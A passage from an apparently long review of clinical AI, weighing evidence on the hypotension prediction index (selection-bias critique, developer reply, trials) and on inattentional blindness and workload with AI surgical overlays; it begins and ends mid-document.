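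*Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* reports a three-group pilot with 75 patients. Hypotension lasted a median of 7 minutes with the index and 46 minutes with standard care, but the anaesthetists giving standard care could not see the advanced monitoring. The index group had a prediction, extra measurements and a treatment plan, so the comparison with standard care cannot separate their effects.

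Mixed results like these are easier to interpret if one breaks the process down:

share of episodes prevented = share predicted in time × share of those treated × share of treated episodes that the treatment averts

If the index predicts 90% of episodes in time, anaesthetists treat half of those, and treatment averts two thirds of the treated episodes, the system prevents 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.67, or 30%, of all episodes. Better predictions could raise this to only 33%, while treating every predicted episode would raise it to 60%. Patients benefit only if the prevented episodes would have harmed them.

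### The selection-bias argument

The main dispute about prediction concerns the samples that the developers used to train and test the index. Enevoldsen and Vistisen, two researchers in Aarhus, argue as follows:

1. The developers took each "hypotension" sample from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment.
2. They took each "no hypotension" sample from the middle of a 30-minute stretch in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg.
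3. In the resulting data, every sample with a pressure below 75 mmHg therefore came from a patient who was about to become hypotensive.
4. A model trained on these data would learn that a pressure below 75 mmHg always leads to hypotension. In real operations, the pressure often dips to 70 and recovers.
5. The developers tested the model on samples chosen in the same way, so this false rule also worked in the test and inflated the measured accuracy.

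The first two points come from the developers' description of their method, and the third follows from them. The fourth is an inference, because outsiders cannot inspect the model. A later position paper, *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024), still said only that the bias "may have" forced the index to learn almost entirely from the current pressure.

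In the original results, the index caught more than 60% of episodes five minutes ahead at one threshold, with almost no false alarms. An accompanying editorial, *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, calls such accuracy possible but unlikely, because blood loss, the surgeon's handling of tissue and the anaesthetic can all change blood pressure unexpectedly.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen used simulated data to show how the selection could produce this result. As a simple example of the same effect, suppose pressures before hypotension follow a bell curve centred on 75 mmHg and other pressures follow one centred on 85 mmHg, both with a standard deviation of 10. An alarm that sounds below 75 mmHg catches half of the episodes and sounds falsely for 16% of the other samples. If a researcher deletes all the "no hypotension" samples below 75 mmHg, the same alarm has no false alarms.

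The area under the curve (AUC), the usual summary of accuracy, also rises in this example, from 0.76 to 0.84, although the patients and the alarm are the same. The AUC is the probability that a sample from before an episode gets a higher risk score than one from the other group; guessing gives 0.5.

Most of the later studies that seemed to confirm the index's accuracy are inconclusive. Enevoldsen and Vistisen examined eight. Three selected their samples in the same way, and another three had similarly skewed results but did not explain their selection. One study that avoided the problem found an AUC of only 0.768, but it included just 77 episodes. Only one of the eight compared the index with current blood pressure. The index did clearly better, with an AUC of 0.926 against 0.807, but that study's results were also suspiciously skewed.

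In Ligtenberg's thesis, the share of alerts followed by hypotension was 41%, 83% or 100%, depending on the validation method.

### The developers' reply

Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) answered in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, using data on 2,022 patients from nine earlier studies. Several authors work for Edwards, and most of the others have received fees or research funding from it. The team repeated the original analysis, then ran a second one that took every usable 20-second reading outside a hypotensive episode and checked whether hypotension followed. The table gives the AUCs for patients with a tube in an artery.

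| Time ahead | Index, original method | Index, all readings | Current pressure, all readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

The index's accuracy fell only slightly, and Davies and colleagues conclude that it predicts hypotension well whichever method is used. But the last column supports the critics' more important claim, because the number already on the monitor predicted hypotension at least as well as the index did.

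Davies and colleagues argue against treating the index and the current pressure as equivalent. They report that the current pressure is not one of the 23 features, and that at 75 mmHg the index could be anywhere from 7 to 98. The index is therefore not a simple copy of the pressure, but those values are the extremes among about four million readings, and a model can recover the pressure from features that vary with it. The pressure explained 77% of the variation in the index. A 2025 review, *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, cites a study of 100 patients in which the rank correlation between the index and the pressure was 0.99, so ranking the readings by either one gives almost exactly the same order of risk.

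They also argue that any slowly changing measurement predicts its own future. Current heart rate, for instance, predicted with an AUC of 0.973 whether heart rate would be below 60 beats per minute ten minutes later. This explains why current blood pressure is such a good predictor, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the index still needs to know how much the index adds to what current pressure already predicts.

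Their most practical objection concerns unnecessary treatment. The best cut-off for predicting hypotension from the pressure alone was 72 mmHg, but only 18% of readings at 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so an anaesthetist who treated every such reading would usually do so unnecessarily. Davies and colleagues also calculate that the index classifies readings better than the pressure does, though the size of the advantage depends mostly on how errors are weighted. The improvement is 7.6% if false alarms and missed episodes count equally, and 45% if avoiding false alarms gets ten times the weight.

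### The index against an ordinary pressure alarm

Testing that objection requires applying the same rules to both alarms. Rellum and colleagues, three of whom had also signed the developers' reply, did this with their Amsterdam recordings, which contained 448 episodes of hypotension. They counted an alert as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began.

| Alert | Average warning time | Followed by hypotension | Episodes missed |
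|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85, instant | 2.4 min | 31% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 for 40 seconds | 2.6 min | 56% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 70 mmHg, instant | 1.8 min | 32% | 1.4% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg, instant | 2.2 min | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg, instant | 3.5 min | 20% | 3.0% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg for 40 seconds | No difference from the index at 85 for 40 seconds | 50% | 0.5% |

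The index's on-screen alerts are correct about twice as often as the alarms that hospitals can set today. Most of that advantage disappears when low pressure also has to last 40 seconds before the pressure alarm sounds, because the wait works almost as well with ordinary pressure readings as with the index.

*The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, an observational study of 100 patients, similarly found that an alarm set at 73 mmHg agreed with the index's alarm 97% of the time.

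A cleverer use of the pressure did much worse. Rellum and colleagues tested a formula that extends the recent trend in a straight line:

predicted pressure = 2 × (pressure now) − (pressure n minutes ago)

If the pressure was 76 mmHg a minute ago and is 70 now, the formula predicts 64 a minute from now. But pressure rarely falls in a straight line, and a small rise just before an episode can cancel the warning. The formula missed 96% of episodes when predicting five minutes ahead.

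Recordings cannot show how anaesthetists would respond to each alarm. Existing monitors would also need changes to support a 40-second pressure alarm, and Rellum and colleagues want the alarm tested as rigorously as the index before anyone treats the two as interchangeable.

### The trial of the two alarms

*Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, a protocol published by Mulder, Florax and colleagues in early 2026, describes a trial of 142 adults having moderate- or high-risk non-cardiac surgery at one Dutch hospital. The monitor sounds an alarm when the index passes 85 in one group, and when the mean arterial pressure drops below 72 mmHg in the other. The researchers cover part of the screen so that the anaesthetist does not know which alarm is in use. The main outcome is the amount of hypotension, measured by both depth and duration.

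This design fixes the main weakness of the earlier trials, because both groups get an early alarm. According to the trial's entry in a Dutch registry, Onderzoek met Mensen, the index may help mainly by making clinicians pay more attention to blood pressure. If so, a plain alarm should work just as well.

The trial uses a non-inferiority framework, which tests whether the cheaper or simpler option is at most slightly worse. The researchers choose in advance the largest acceptable difference, called the margin. They then calculate a confidence interval for the difference:

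difference = hypotension with the pressure alarm − hypotension with the index

The pressure alarm is non-inferior if the whole interval lies below the margin. If the margin were 10 units, for example, an interval from −12 to 6 would show non-inferiority, one from −5 to 20 would be inconclusive, and one from 12 to 30 would show that the index prevents meaningfully more hypotension.

A non-inferior result would largely settle whether hospitals need the index to prevent hypotension, provided that anaesthetists acted on the alarms. Anaesthetists are free to ignore the alarms, and if they ignored most of them in both groups, the results would be similar even if one alarm were much better. The share of alarms treated in each group will be almost as important as the main result. With 142 patients, the trial is too small to compare rates of kidney injury or death.

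*Haemodynamics during surgery*, a thesis by Florax (2024), reports a randomised trial in which a raised pressure alarm "could effectively substitute" the index. Florax is also an author of the protocol, so this is probably the trial it describes. The full results do not seem to have appeared in a journal yet, and without the confidence interval it is hard to judge how firm the conclusion is.

### Alerts that nobody acts on

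A prediction can prevent hypotension only if the anaesthetist responds to it. Half of the alerts in the 2020 pilot went untreated, and the trial report suggests this was because the warning time was short, the flowchart was complicated, or clinicians ignored the alert. In an analysis planned after the results were in, patients in the index group did have less hypotension when the researchers counted only episodes in which clinicians intervened. This would be expected if the problem was that clinicians did not respond, but it is weak evidence because they chose which episodes to treat and may have chosen those that were easiest to correct.

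An anaesthetist can also be right to leave an alert untreated. If hypotension follows only 31% of instant alerts, as in Amsterdam, treating half of them could still cover every patient who needs it. The proportion of alerts treated measures how closely clinicians follow the protocol, so a higher figure could mean better prevention or more unnecessary treatment.

Edwards sponsored a larger trial, SMART-BP, to test whether the index reduces complications within 30 days of surgery. According to trials.co's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, a copy of the registry entry, the company stopped the trial in December 2022 after enrolling 406 patients at 11 US hospitals. The stated reason was that staff had not followed the study protocol during data collection.

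Simpler instructions may help. In *Hypotension prediction index smart alerts and trends to improve compliance* (2025), Guerra-Londono, Hand and colleagues tested alerts that also display the most likely cause of the predicted fall in blood pressure, so that the anaesthetist has less to work out. In 122 patients at several US hospitals, 77.1% of the alerts led to a timely treatment that matched the protocol. The patients spent a median of 2.9 minutes below 65 mmHg.

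The higher response rate is encouraging compared with the pilot's 50%, but the study had no comparison group, and its hospitals, patients and definition of a proper response differed from the pilot's. Staff who know that researchers are counting their responses may also respond more often than in ordinary work, when alarm fatigue could affect them more.

### Less hypotension but no fewer complications

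Even if the prediction is right and the anaesthetist acts, the treatment may not help the patient. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in the largest trial of the index, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, with 917 patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan. All the hospitals had experience with the index. In one group, a score above 80 triggered treatment with fluid or drugs. In the other, anaesthetists used any monitoring they preferred except the index.

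Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 28 of 459 patients with the index (6.1%) and 32 of 458 without it (7.0%). The risk ratio was 0.89 (95% interval 0.54 to 1.49), which is compatible with a large benefit, no effect or considerable harm. Overall complications were slightly more common with the index (31.9% against 29.7%), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The median hospital stay was six days in both groups.

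The trial cannot show where the process failed, because the researchers did not record blood pressure during the operations or check whether anaesthetists followed the protocol. The index group may have had just as much hypotension as the other group, or it may have had much less without any benefit to the kidneys. The trial was also too small to detect a modest effect. If the true rates were 7.0% and 6.1%, a trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference.

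*Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes* (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight trials with 1,534 patients. Patients whose treatment was guided by the index spent about 20 minutes less in hypotension (95% interval 8 to 33 minutes), but there was no clear difference in kidney injury, complications, deaths or length of stay.

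The results for time in hypotension and for complications come largely from different patients. Seven small trials with a total of 617 patients measured time in hypotension, while the complication figures come from four trials with 1,310 patients, including 917 in the 28-hospital trial. The meta-analysis also rates the hypotension results at high risk of bias, mainly because anaesthetists knew which patients had the index and could have watched those patients' blood pressure more closely.

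*Year in Review 2025* summarises a trial of 150 people having lung surgery, in which treatment began when the index reached 70. Using the index to guide treatment reduced the number and total duration of hypotensive episodes. It did not reduce kidney injury, which affected 5 of 75 patients in one group and 3 of 71 in the other. With eight cases in all, the trial could have detected only a very large effect on kidney injury.

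Early treatment can also do harm. In the 2021 trial, patients in the index group had less hypotension but more high blood pressure, and they received more phenylephrine, a vasopressor. Davies and colleagues note that higher doses of vasopressors are associated with worse outcomes, although sicker patients need more of these drugs. Treating patients whose pressure would have recovered without help could partly offset any benefit from preventing low pressure.

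Trials without the index also raise doubts about how much patients gain from higher pressure. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) describes a trial in which anaesthetists kept the mean pressure above 70, 80 or 90 mmHg, depending on each patient's predicted risk of hypotension. Researchers planned to enrol 5,000 patients but stopped early because a benefit had become unlikely. Six months after surgery, the average score on a disability questionnaire, on which lower scores mean less disability, was 17.7 with this approach and 18.2 with routine care.

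ReachMD reports a similar result from a 2026 meta-analysis of 15 trials with 15,603 adults. Higher pressure targets did not improve the main outcomes after surgery. Fewer patients became delirious, but the evidence was too limited for a firm conclusion.

These trials tested pressure targets, so they do not rule out a benefit from warning of a sudden, deep fall. Such falls may be more harmful than the brief dips just below 65 mmHg that make up much of the hypotension in trials of the index. A trial to test this would have to enrol patients at risk of severe hypotension and record their blood pressure, every alert, every treatment and their outcomes.

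## Attention: what surgeons miss when information is overlaid

An accurate, timely outline can still cause harm if the surgeon following it overlooks something it does not mark. For example, a surgeon guided to the sella might miss a swab at the edge of the picture. In three of the four experiments on this problem, people with an overlay noticed less outside their task, even when the guidance helped them do the task.

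### What counts as inattentional blindness

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to another task. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration, in which people watch a video and count how often players in white shirts pass a ball. About half fail to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

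People can look at something without noticing it. In another experiment from the review, 20 of 24 radiologists searching chest scans for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. More than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Overlaying two things doesn't ensure that people notice both. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), a study of displays for drivers, describes an early experiment in which people watched two superimposed videos and easily followed one while ignoring the other. Similarly, a surgeon may attend only to a line drawn over tissue, even though both are in view.

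Other lapses can look like inattentional blindness. A distracted surgeon misses something because a noise or a false prompt has pulled attention away from the task, whereas inattentional blindness comes from concentrating on the task. A surgeon with divided attention knows that something, such as a bleeding vessel, may appear and keeps some attention free for it. People also miss things they are looking for, especially rare ones, and may stop searching after finding the first one. If a solid patch of colour completely covers a swab, missing it isn't inattentional blindness, because the swab is no longer visible.

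The patient is equally badly off in every case, but the remedies differ. Tests of attention and memory predict fairly well how people cope with divided attention, but a meta-analysis of 74 samples that Hults and colleagues cite found that they hardly predict who will notice an unexpected object. Hospitals therefore probably can't solve the problem by selecting attentive staff, and more training may not help people notice things that nobody expects. The review suggests an additional check by someone with a different task.

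### Four experiments with surgical overlays

*Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation* (Dixon, Daly and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 32 ear, nose and throat surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a model cadaver. Fifteen saw internal structures, such as the carotid arteries, outlined on the endoscope's picture, and the other 17 saw the ordinary picture. The cadaver also contained a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, but the researchers mentioned neither. The overlay group navigated more accurately, but only one of them noticed the screw and none noticed the nerve, even though the overlay outlined the optic nerves.

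In a second experiment by the same team, all 50 participants had navigation information and considerable experience with endoscopes. Half saw the information on the endoscope picture and half on a separate monitor. Both groups navigated equally well, but more people noticed the screw when the information was on the separate monitor. The nerve was less conspicuous than before, and only one of the 50 noticed it.

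Hani Marcus and colleagues asked 50 medical students and junior doctors to find an aneurysm in a model head using a probe. They included a surgical clip to test whether participants would notice something unexpected. Ten participants had no guidance, ten had three views of the brain on a separate screen, and 30 had an overlay: a solid model, a wire mesh, or partly transparent contours that appeared only on demand. Every kind of guidance made participants faster and more precise.

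In the last experiment, by Hughes-Hallett and colleagues, 73 surgeons and residents watched a recording of a robotic kidney operation with a solid overlay, a wireframe overlay or no overlay. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. About half of the viewers had to count the movements of two instruments, and the rest only watched.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | Display | Noticed it |
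|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon, first | Screw or nerve | No overlay | 12 of 17 |
| | | Overlay | 1 of 15 |
| Dixon, second | Screw | Separate monitor | 15 of 25 |
| | | Overlay | 8 of 25 |
| Marcus | Clip | No guidance | 9 of 10 |
| | | Separate screen | 4 of 10 |
| | | Solid overlay | 2 of 10 |
| | | Wire-mesh overlay | 4 of 10 |
| | | Overlay on demand | 4 of 10 |
| Hughes-Hallett | Swab | No overlay | 7 of 24 |
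| | | Wireframe overlay | 7 of 24 |
| | | Solid overlay | 5 of 25 |

Hughes-Hallett's team found that the overlay had no clear effect on what people noticed, but counting had a strong effect. Only 3 of the 39 people who were counting noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who were just watching. About nine in ten noticed the suture in the centre, whatever the display or task.

### Clutter, narrowed search or extra work

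One explanation is that the overlay's lines and colours clutter the picture, competing with the tissue for attention and making a foreign object harder to pick out. This fits both of Dixon's experiments, and in the second, participants noticed more when the guidance was moved off the picture. But the Marcus participants with a separate screen had a clear view of the scene and noticed the clip no more often than those who looked through a wire mesh. The overlays in the kidney video also cluttered the picture but had little effect on noticing.

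Guidance may also narrow the search by taking people straight to the target, so they see less of what they would have come across while looking for it. In the Marcus experiment, guided participants also finished sooner, so they probably had the clip in view for less time. Narrowed search would explain why guidance on a separate screen led participants to miss as much as most of the overlays did. It also fits the kidney video, where viewers had no target to find and could not steer the camera.

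Gaze recordings support part of this account. In *Telestration with augmented reality improves surgical performance through gaze guidance* (2023), Felinska, Fuchs and colleagues trained 40 medical students in keyhole surgery. An instructor explained each step either with words alone or with words and an image of a pointing hand projected onto the students' screen. With the hand, the students looked at the target after an average of 0.21 seconds, compared with 2.04 seconds with words alone, and made far fewer errors. The study did not measure what they overlooked elsewhere on the screen.

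However, narrowed search does not explain Dixon's second experiment, because both groups had the same guidance to the same target and should have searched equally narrowly. Perhaps people who look away to a second monitor take in the main picture afresh when they look back, but the experiment didn't test this.

The third possible explanation is extra work. *The dual system model of distraction* (2025) summarises load theory, which holds that a demanding task may leave too little attention to process anything irrelevant to it. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues argue that Dixon's overlay users had the extra work of keeping a tracked probe and a reference frame in a camera's line of sight. The kidney video provides direct evidence that a heavier task can make people miss a swab. But in Dixon's second experiment, the people who had to look back and forth between two screens arguably had more to do,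 and they noticed more. Guidance also made the Marcus task quicker and more precise. One would not expect that from a heavier load, although people can work faster while concentrating harder.

Narrowed search fits three of the four experiments, more than either of the other explanations. Task load can clearly produce the same failure without any overlay. The case for clutter depends mainly on Dixon's second experiment, one of the statistically weaker results.

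### How firm the results are

All four experiments were small, partly because each participant can provide only one proper measurement. Someone who has been asked about a screw will look for screws next time.

Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the display had no effect. That probability is about 0.0003 for Dixon's first experiment, so chance is a poor explanation. It is 0.09 for the screw in the second experiment, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

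The Marcus groups were too small to rank the displays. Noticing by 4 out of 10 participants is compatible with a true rate from 12 to 74%. Across the four guided groups combined, 14 of 40 participants noticed, compared with 9 of 10 without guidance (p ≈ 0.003). There is therefore much stronger evidence that guidance reduced noticing than that one form of guidance is safer than another.

The kidney video experiment does not rule out an effect of overlays either. With an overlay, 12 of 49 people noticed the swab, compared with 7 of 24 without one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better with an overlay. An effect would also have been hard to detect because almost everyone saw the suture and almost nobody who was counting saw the swab.

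Hults and colleagues raise another problem with three of the experiments, which used two unexpected objects at once. A participant who spots the first has a reason to look for more, so the second may no longer be unexpected. Two objects also give people two chances to notice something. If half the participants would notice each object alone, and the two chances are independent, three quarters will notice at least one.

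This probably matters little for Dixon's first result. Without the overlay, 12 of 17 people noticed at least one object. Seven noticed the screw and seven noticed the nerve, so only two noticed both, and finding one object evidently did not lead most people to the other. The overlay group had the same two chances, but only 1 of 15 noticed at least one object, so the pairing cannot easily account for the gap between the groups.

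The measures of noticing are less satisfactory. Dixon's team asked four questions, ranging from whether participants had noticed anything unusual to whether they had noticed a screw. Only 4 of the 32 participants reported something when asked the general question, so the result depends heavily on the more specific ones. Hults and colleagues object that Dixon's team didn't specify which question was the main measure. The Marcus paper says only that the researchers prompted participants.

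People may also see more than they report. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) tested the standard question, whether people noticed anything unusual, on 25,000 people online. In one experiment, a red line appeared unexpectedly beside the shapes participants were judging, and 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 64% of these people answered correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

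In another experiment, some participants saw no extra object but still had to answer the question. "Yes" answers came from 71% of those who had seen an object (the hit rate) and about 7% of those who had not (the false-alarm rate). Signal detection theory uses these two rates to separate how well people detect something from how willing they are to report it:

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

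bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Here the two positions are 0.55 and −1.45, so sensitivity is 2.0 and bias is 0.45. A positive bias means people lean towards answering "no".

Some of Dixon's participants may therefore have had a faint impression of the screw and denied it. There was no comparison group without a screw to find, so we can't tell whether the overlay made people see less or made them less willing to say "yes". Reluctance alone seems unlikely to have produced a gap as large as the one in the first experiment. In an operation, an impression too faint to mention would not help the patient much anyway.

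### From navigation overlays to AI overlays

Surgical navigation overlays typically show hidden anatomy from a scan and rely on tracking equipment to line it up with the patient. Most of today's AI overlays label what the camera can already see, so the surgeon doesn't have to keep a tracked probe in view, which removes one source of extra work. But an AI outline can flicker or jump to the wrong tissue, so it may distract the surgeon in ways that a stable model from a scan would not.

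An AI outline probably carries the same risk of narrowing the surgeon's search, because it also draws attention to particular structures. Dixon's overlay outlined the carotid arteries near the base of the skull, and so did the London model once the team had added those arteries.

A large test of an AI overlay found a benefit, but for a different kind of task. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 150 surgeons to watch five recordings with or without colouring by Eureka, the system surgeons at St Mark's used. Three recordings showed real injuries, two to a ureter (the tube from kidney to bladder) and one to the pancreas. The surgeons had to pause the video when they thought an injury had occurred.

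| Injury | Recognised with Eureka | Recognised without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 40% | 23% |
| Ureter, difficult operation | 51% | 28% |
| Pancreas | 77% | 71% |

The difference for the pancreas could be due to chance. Surgeons with Eureka were also more likely to recognise the ureter injuries during the 10 to 18 seconds in which they happened (20% against 5% in the routine operation, and 19% against 4% in the difficult one), but about four in five of them still missed each injury during that time. The overlay did not significantly change how often surgeons correctly judged that the two uninjured recordings showed no injury.

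These surgeons knew that some of the videos contained injuries, and Eureka coloured the organ at risk. The study therefore shows that an overlay can help people find something they are looking for in or near a marked structure. Dixon asked whether people notice things that they are not looking for and the overlay does not mark. During a single operation, an overlay could plausibly help a surgeon find an expected injury and also make them more likely to miss something unexpected.

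Among surgeons with an advanced certificate in keyhole surgery, fewer recognised the pancreas injury with Eureka (19 of 27) than without it (22 of 26). The difference was not statistically significant, and it came from one of several exploratory comparisons. Ryu and colleagues suggest that overlays may occasionally distract experts or interfere with how they usually look at the image, but they call this speculative, and they did not track the surgeons' eyes. One of the researchers works for Eureka's maker but took no part in the analysis.

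Eye-tracking evidence about AI prompts comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible polyps on live video. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) found that false prompts often drew doctors' gaze and held their attention well after disappearing, both in a controlled test and during live procedures. The time a false prompt spends on screen therefore understates how long it distracts the doctor from the search.

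Nobody seems to have repeated Dixon's experiment with a current AI overlay.

### Designs meant to limit the cost

A designer can put the guidance beside the surgical picture instead of on it. In 2019, *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* reported a trial in which 36 experienced surgeons removed gallbladders on a simulator. One group had an overlay perfectly aligned with the anatomy, which is possible only in simulation. A second had an unaligned model beside the picture, and a third had no guidance.

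Both guided groups caused fewer perforations and serious complications than the group without guidance, and the side-by-side group caused the fewest. The overlay group took the longest to complete the critical dissection and found its guidance more distracting than the side-by-side group did. Better alignment would therefore not remove the drawbacks of an overlay. The trial measured safety, efficiency and workload, not whether surgeons noticed unexpected objects, so it supports the side-by-side design but does not show that it prevents inattentional blindness. The review *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* also suggests showing guidance near the surgical view.

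A separate display also has a drawback, because surgeons looking at it can miss even an expected event on the main screen. *Visual marker-based augmented reality for intraoperative ultrasound in minimally invasive surgery* (2025) used eye-tracking glasses to record where surgeons looked while searching for a target with ultrasound. With the usual arrangement, they had to divide their gaze between the endoscope picture and the ultrasound monitor. In the Marcus study, only 4 of 10 people with a separate screen noticed the clip, which is another reason not to rely on a separate display alone.

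Showing the overlay only on demand, as the London system did, limits how long it can obscure the view or distract the surgeon. This should help most if the problem is clutter. If the problem is that guidance narrows the surgeon's search, the effect may continue after the outline disappears, because the surgeon still knows where to go. In the Marcus experiment, the on-demand overlay did no better than the permanent wire mesh, but with ten people in each group, a real advantage could easily have gone undetected.

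Letting the surgeon choose which structures to mark would also reduce clutter. The training images for the stomach-surgery model from Zhang and colleagues contained 41,066 labelled objects in 4,308 frames, or about 9.5 per frame, and few surgeons would want that many outlines at once. But marking only one structure could narrow the surgeon's search even further, so reducing clutter would not necessarily help the surgeon notice more.

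There is little evidence on how an overlay's colour and style affect what surgeons miss. *Enhanced Surgeons* (Davis, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) varied the colour, opacity and form of an overlay while 12 volunteers without surgical training removed a marble "tumour" from a model liver. Only one volunteer noticed a black plastic spider in the scene. Every volunteer had an overlay, so the experiment cannot show whether the overlay caused the others to miss the spider, and one sighting is not enough to tell which style is best.

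The second check that Hults and colleagues suggest would suit an operating room, where several people can watch the same video. One person could watch the marked video while another watched the unmarked video with no target to find.

Testing such arrangements would take more surgeons than the earlier experiments had. In Dixon's second experiment, noticing dropped from 60% to 32%. A trial would need about 50 people in each group, twice as many as Dixon's team had, for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size. It should use a single unexpected object, include a group without an overlay and fix the wording of the main question in advance.

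## Workload and reliance on the system

Mental workload is the mental effort that a task demands. It depends on the person as well as the task, since practice makes familiar movements automatic and frees attention. An overlay could lower a surgeon's workload by making anatomy easier to find, or raise it by adding something to look at and check. In a simulation trial in London, surgeons operated better with an overlay but reported a higher workload.

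### How researchers measure workload

Researchers cannot observe mental effort directly, so they estimate it from questionnaires, the body's reactions or how well people cope with an extra task. *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery* (Agarwal, Ang and Wong, 2026) concludes that no single method is continuous, unobtrusive, sensitive, specific and realistic at once.

The most common questionnaire is NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. The simplest version averages the ratings:

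workload = (mental + physical + time + effort + frustration + performance) / 6

A large change in one item can be hard to see in the average. If an overlay raised mental demand from 40 to 70 and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only 5 points.

SURG-TLX keeps the three demand ratings from NASA-TLX but replaces the other three with task complexity, stress and distractions. This suits research on overlays because surgeons rate distraction separately and do not rate their own performance.

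Both questionnaires depend on memory. After a three-hour operation, a surgeon gives a single set of ratings for the whole procedure, and a frightening five minutes may affect all of them. Surgeons also know whether they had the AI, so their opinion of it can influence their answers.

A chest strap can record the body's reactions throughout an operation. Under stress, the intervals between heartbeats become shorter and more regular. Researchers often summarise the variation as the root mean square of successive differences:

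RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between each interval and the next)

Intervals between heartbeats of 800, 850, 790 and 840 ms differ by 50, 60 and 50 ms, which gives a root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD) of about 54 ms. A lower RMSSD suggests more stress. But coffee, exercise and talking also affect it, and it does not show whether the stress came from the overlay, the tumour or a disagreement with a colleague.

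Other physical measures have similar problems. Electrodes on the scalp pick up brain activity, but Agarwal and colleagues report that some headsets are uncomfortable and distracting. Infrared light shone into the forehead shows how much oxygen the front of the brain is using, but blood flow there can change for reasons unrelated to thinking. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also when the picture gets darker. Cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, varies with the time of day.

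Methods of measuring workload can also give conflicting results. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which NASA-TLX showed no difference in fatigue between keyhole and robotic surgery, while heart-rate measures suggested less fatigue with the robot.

A secondary task measures how much attention a surgeon has to spare. The surgeon operates on a model and presses a button whenever a light comes on. If the average response slows from 0.5 to 0.9 seconds when the overlay is on, the overlay is probably taking attention. However, the extra task adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and some people neglect it while others neglect the operation. The task would also be hard to justify during surgery on a real patient.

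### Workload, usability and performance

Usability is how easy a system is to use, and performance is how well the person using it does the job. A system with high usability can still add to workload. For example, a pedal that brings up an outline can be easy to press, but the outline may take effort to check.

Researchers often measure usability with the System Usability Scale (SUS), on which people rate ten statements from 1 to 5. Agreement counts in the system's favour on odd-numbered statements and against it on even-numbered ones:

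SUS = 2.5 × [sum of (rating − 1) for odd statements + sum of (5 − rating) for even statements]

The score ranges from 0 to 100. It reflects what people think of the system, so a surgeon could give 100 to an overlay that made no difference to the operation.

Many surgical studies measure performance with the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS). Assessors watch the operation and score skills such as how gently the surgeon handles tissue and how efficiently the surgeon moves. OSATS measures technique, which is related to the patient's outcome but distinct from it.

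### The London simulation trial

*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* reports all three measures for the system that the London team later took into the operating room. Surgeons first tried a prototype in simulated operations while thinking aloud, and the team used their comments to improve the hardware, model and display. Then 19 neurosurgeons (15 trainees and 4 experts) each removed a simulated tumour with and without the AI.

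This is a crossover design, in which each surgeon is compared with themselves. A less skilled surgeon lowers both averages equally, so a small trial can detect a difference it would miss with two separate groups. The team randomised the order so that practice would not favour either condition, and left at least two weeks between operations.

| Average score | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technique (OSATS), all 19 surgeons | 19.79 | 17.32 |
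| Technique, 15 trainees | 19.20 | 16.60 |
| Technique, 4 experts (calculated from the rows above) | 22.0 | 20.0 |
| Workload (SURG-TLX), all 19 surgeons | 26.42 | 22.26 |

Across the whole group, technique scores rose by 14% (p = 0.027) and workload rose by 19% (p = 0.014), both statistically significant changes. Relative to the variation among surgeons, the changes were similar in size, at about 0.6 standard deviations for technique and 0.5 for workload. Usability averaged 75 out of 100, and all the participants called the system a useful training tool.

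The paper attributes the gain mainly to trainees and describes the experts' performance as high and stable. The averages support this only weakly, since they imply that the experts improved by 2.0 points, not much less than the trainees' 2.6. Four experts are too few to show whether experts benefit.

### Why better performance can take more effort

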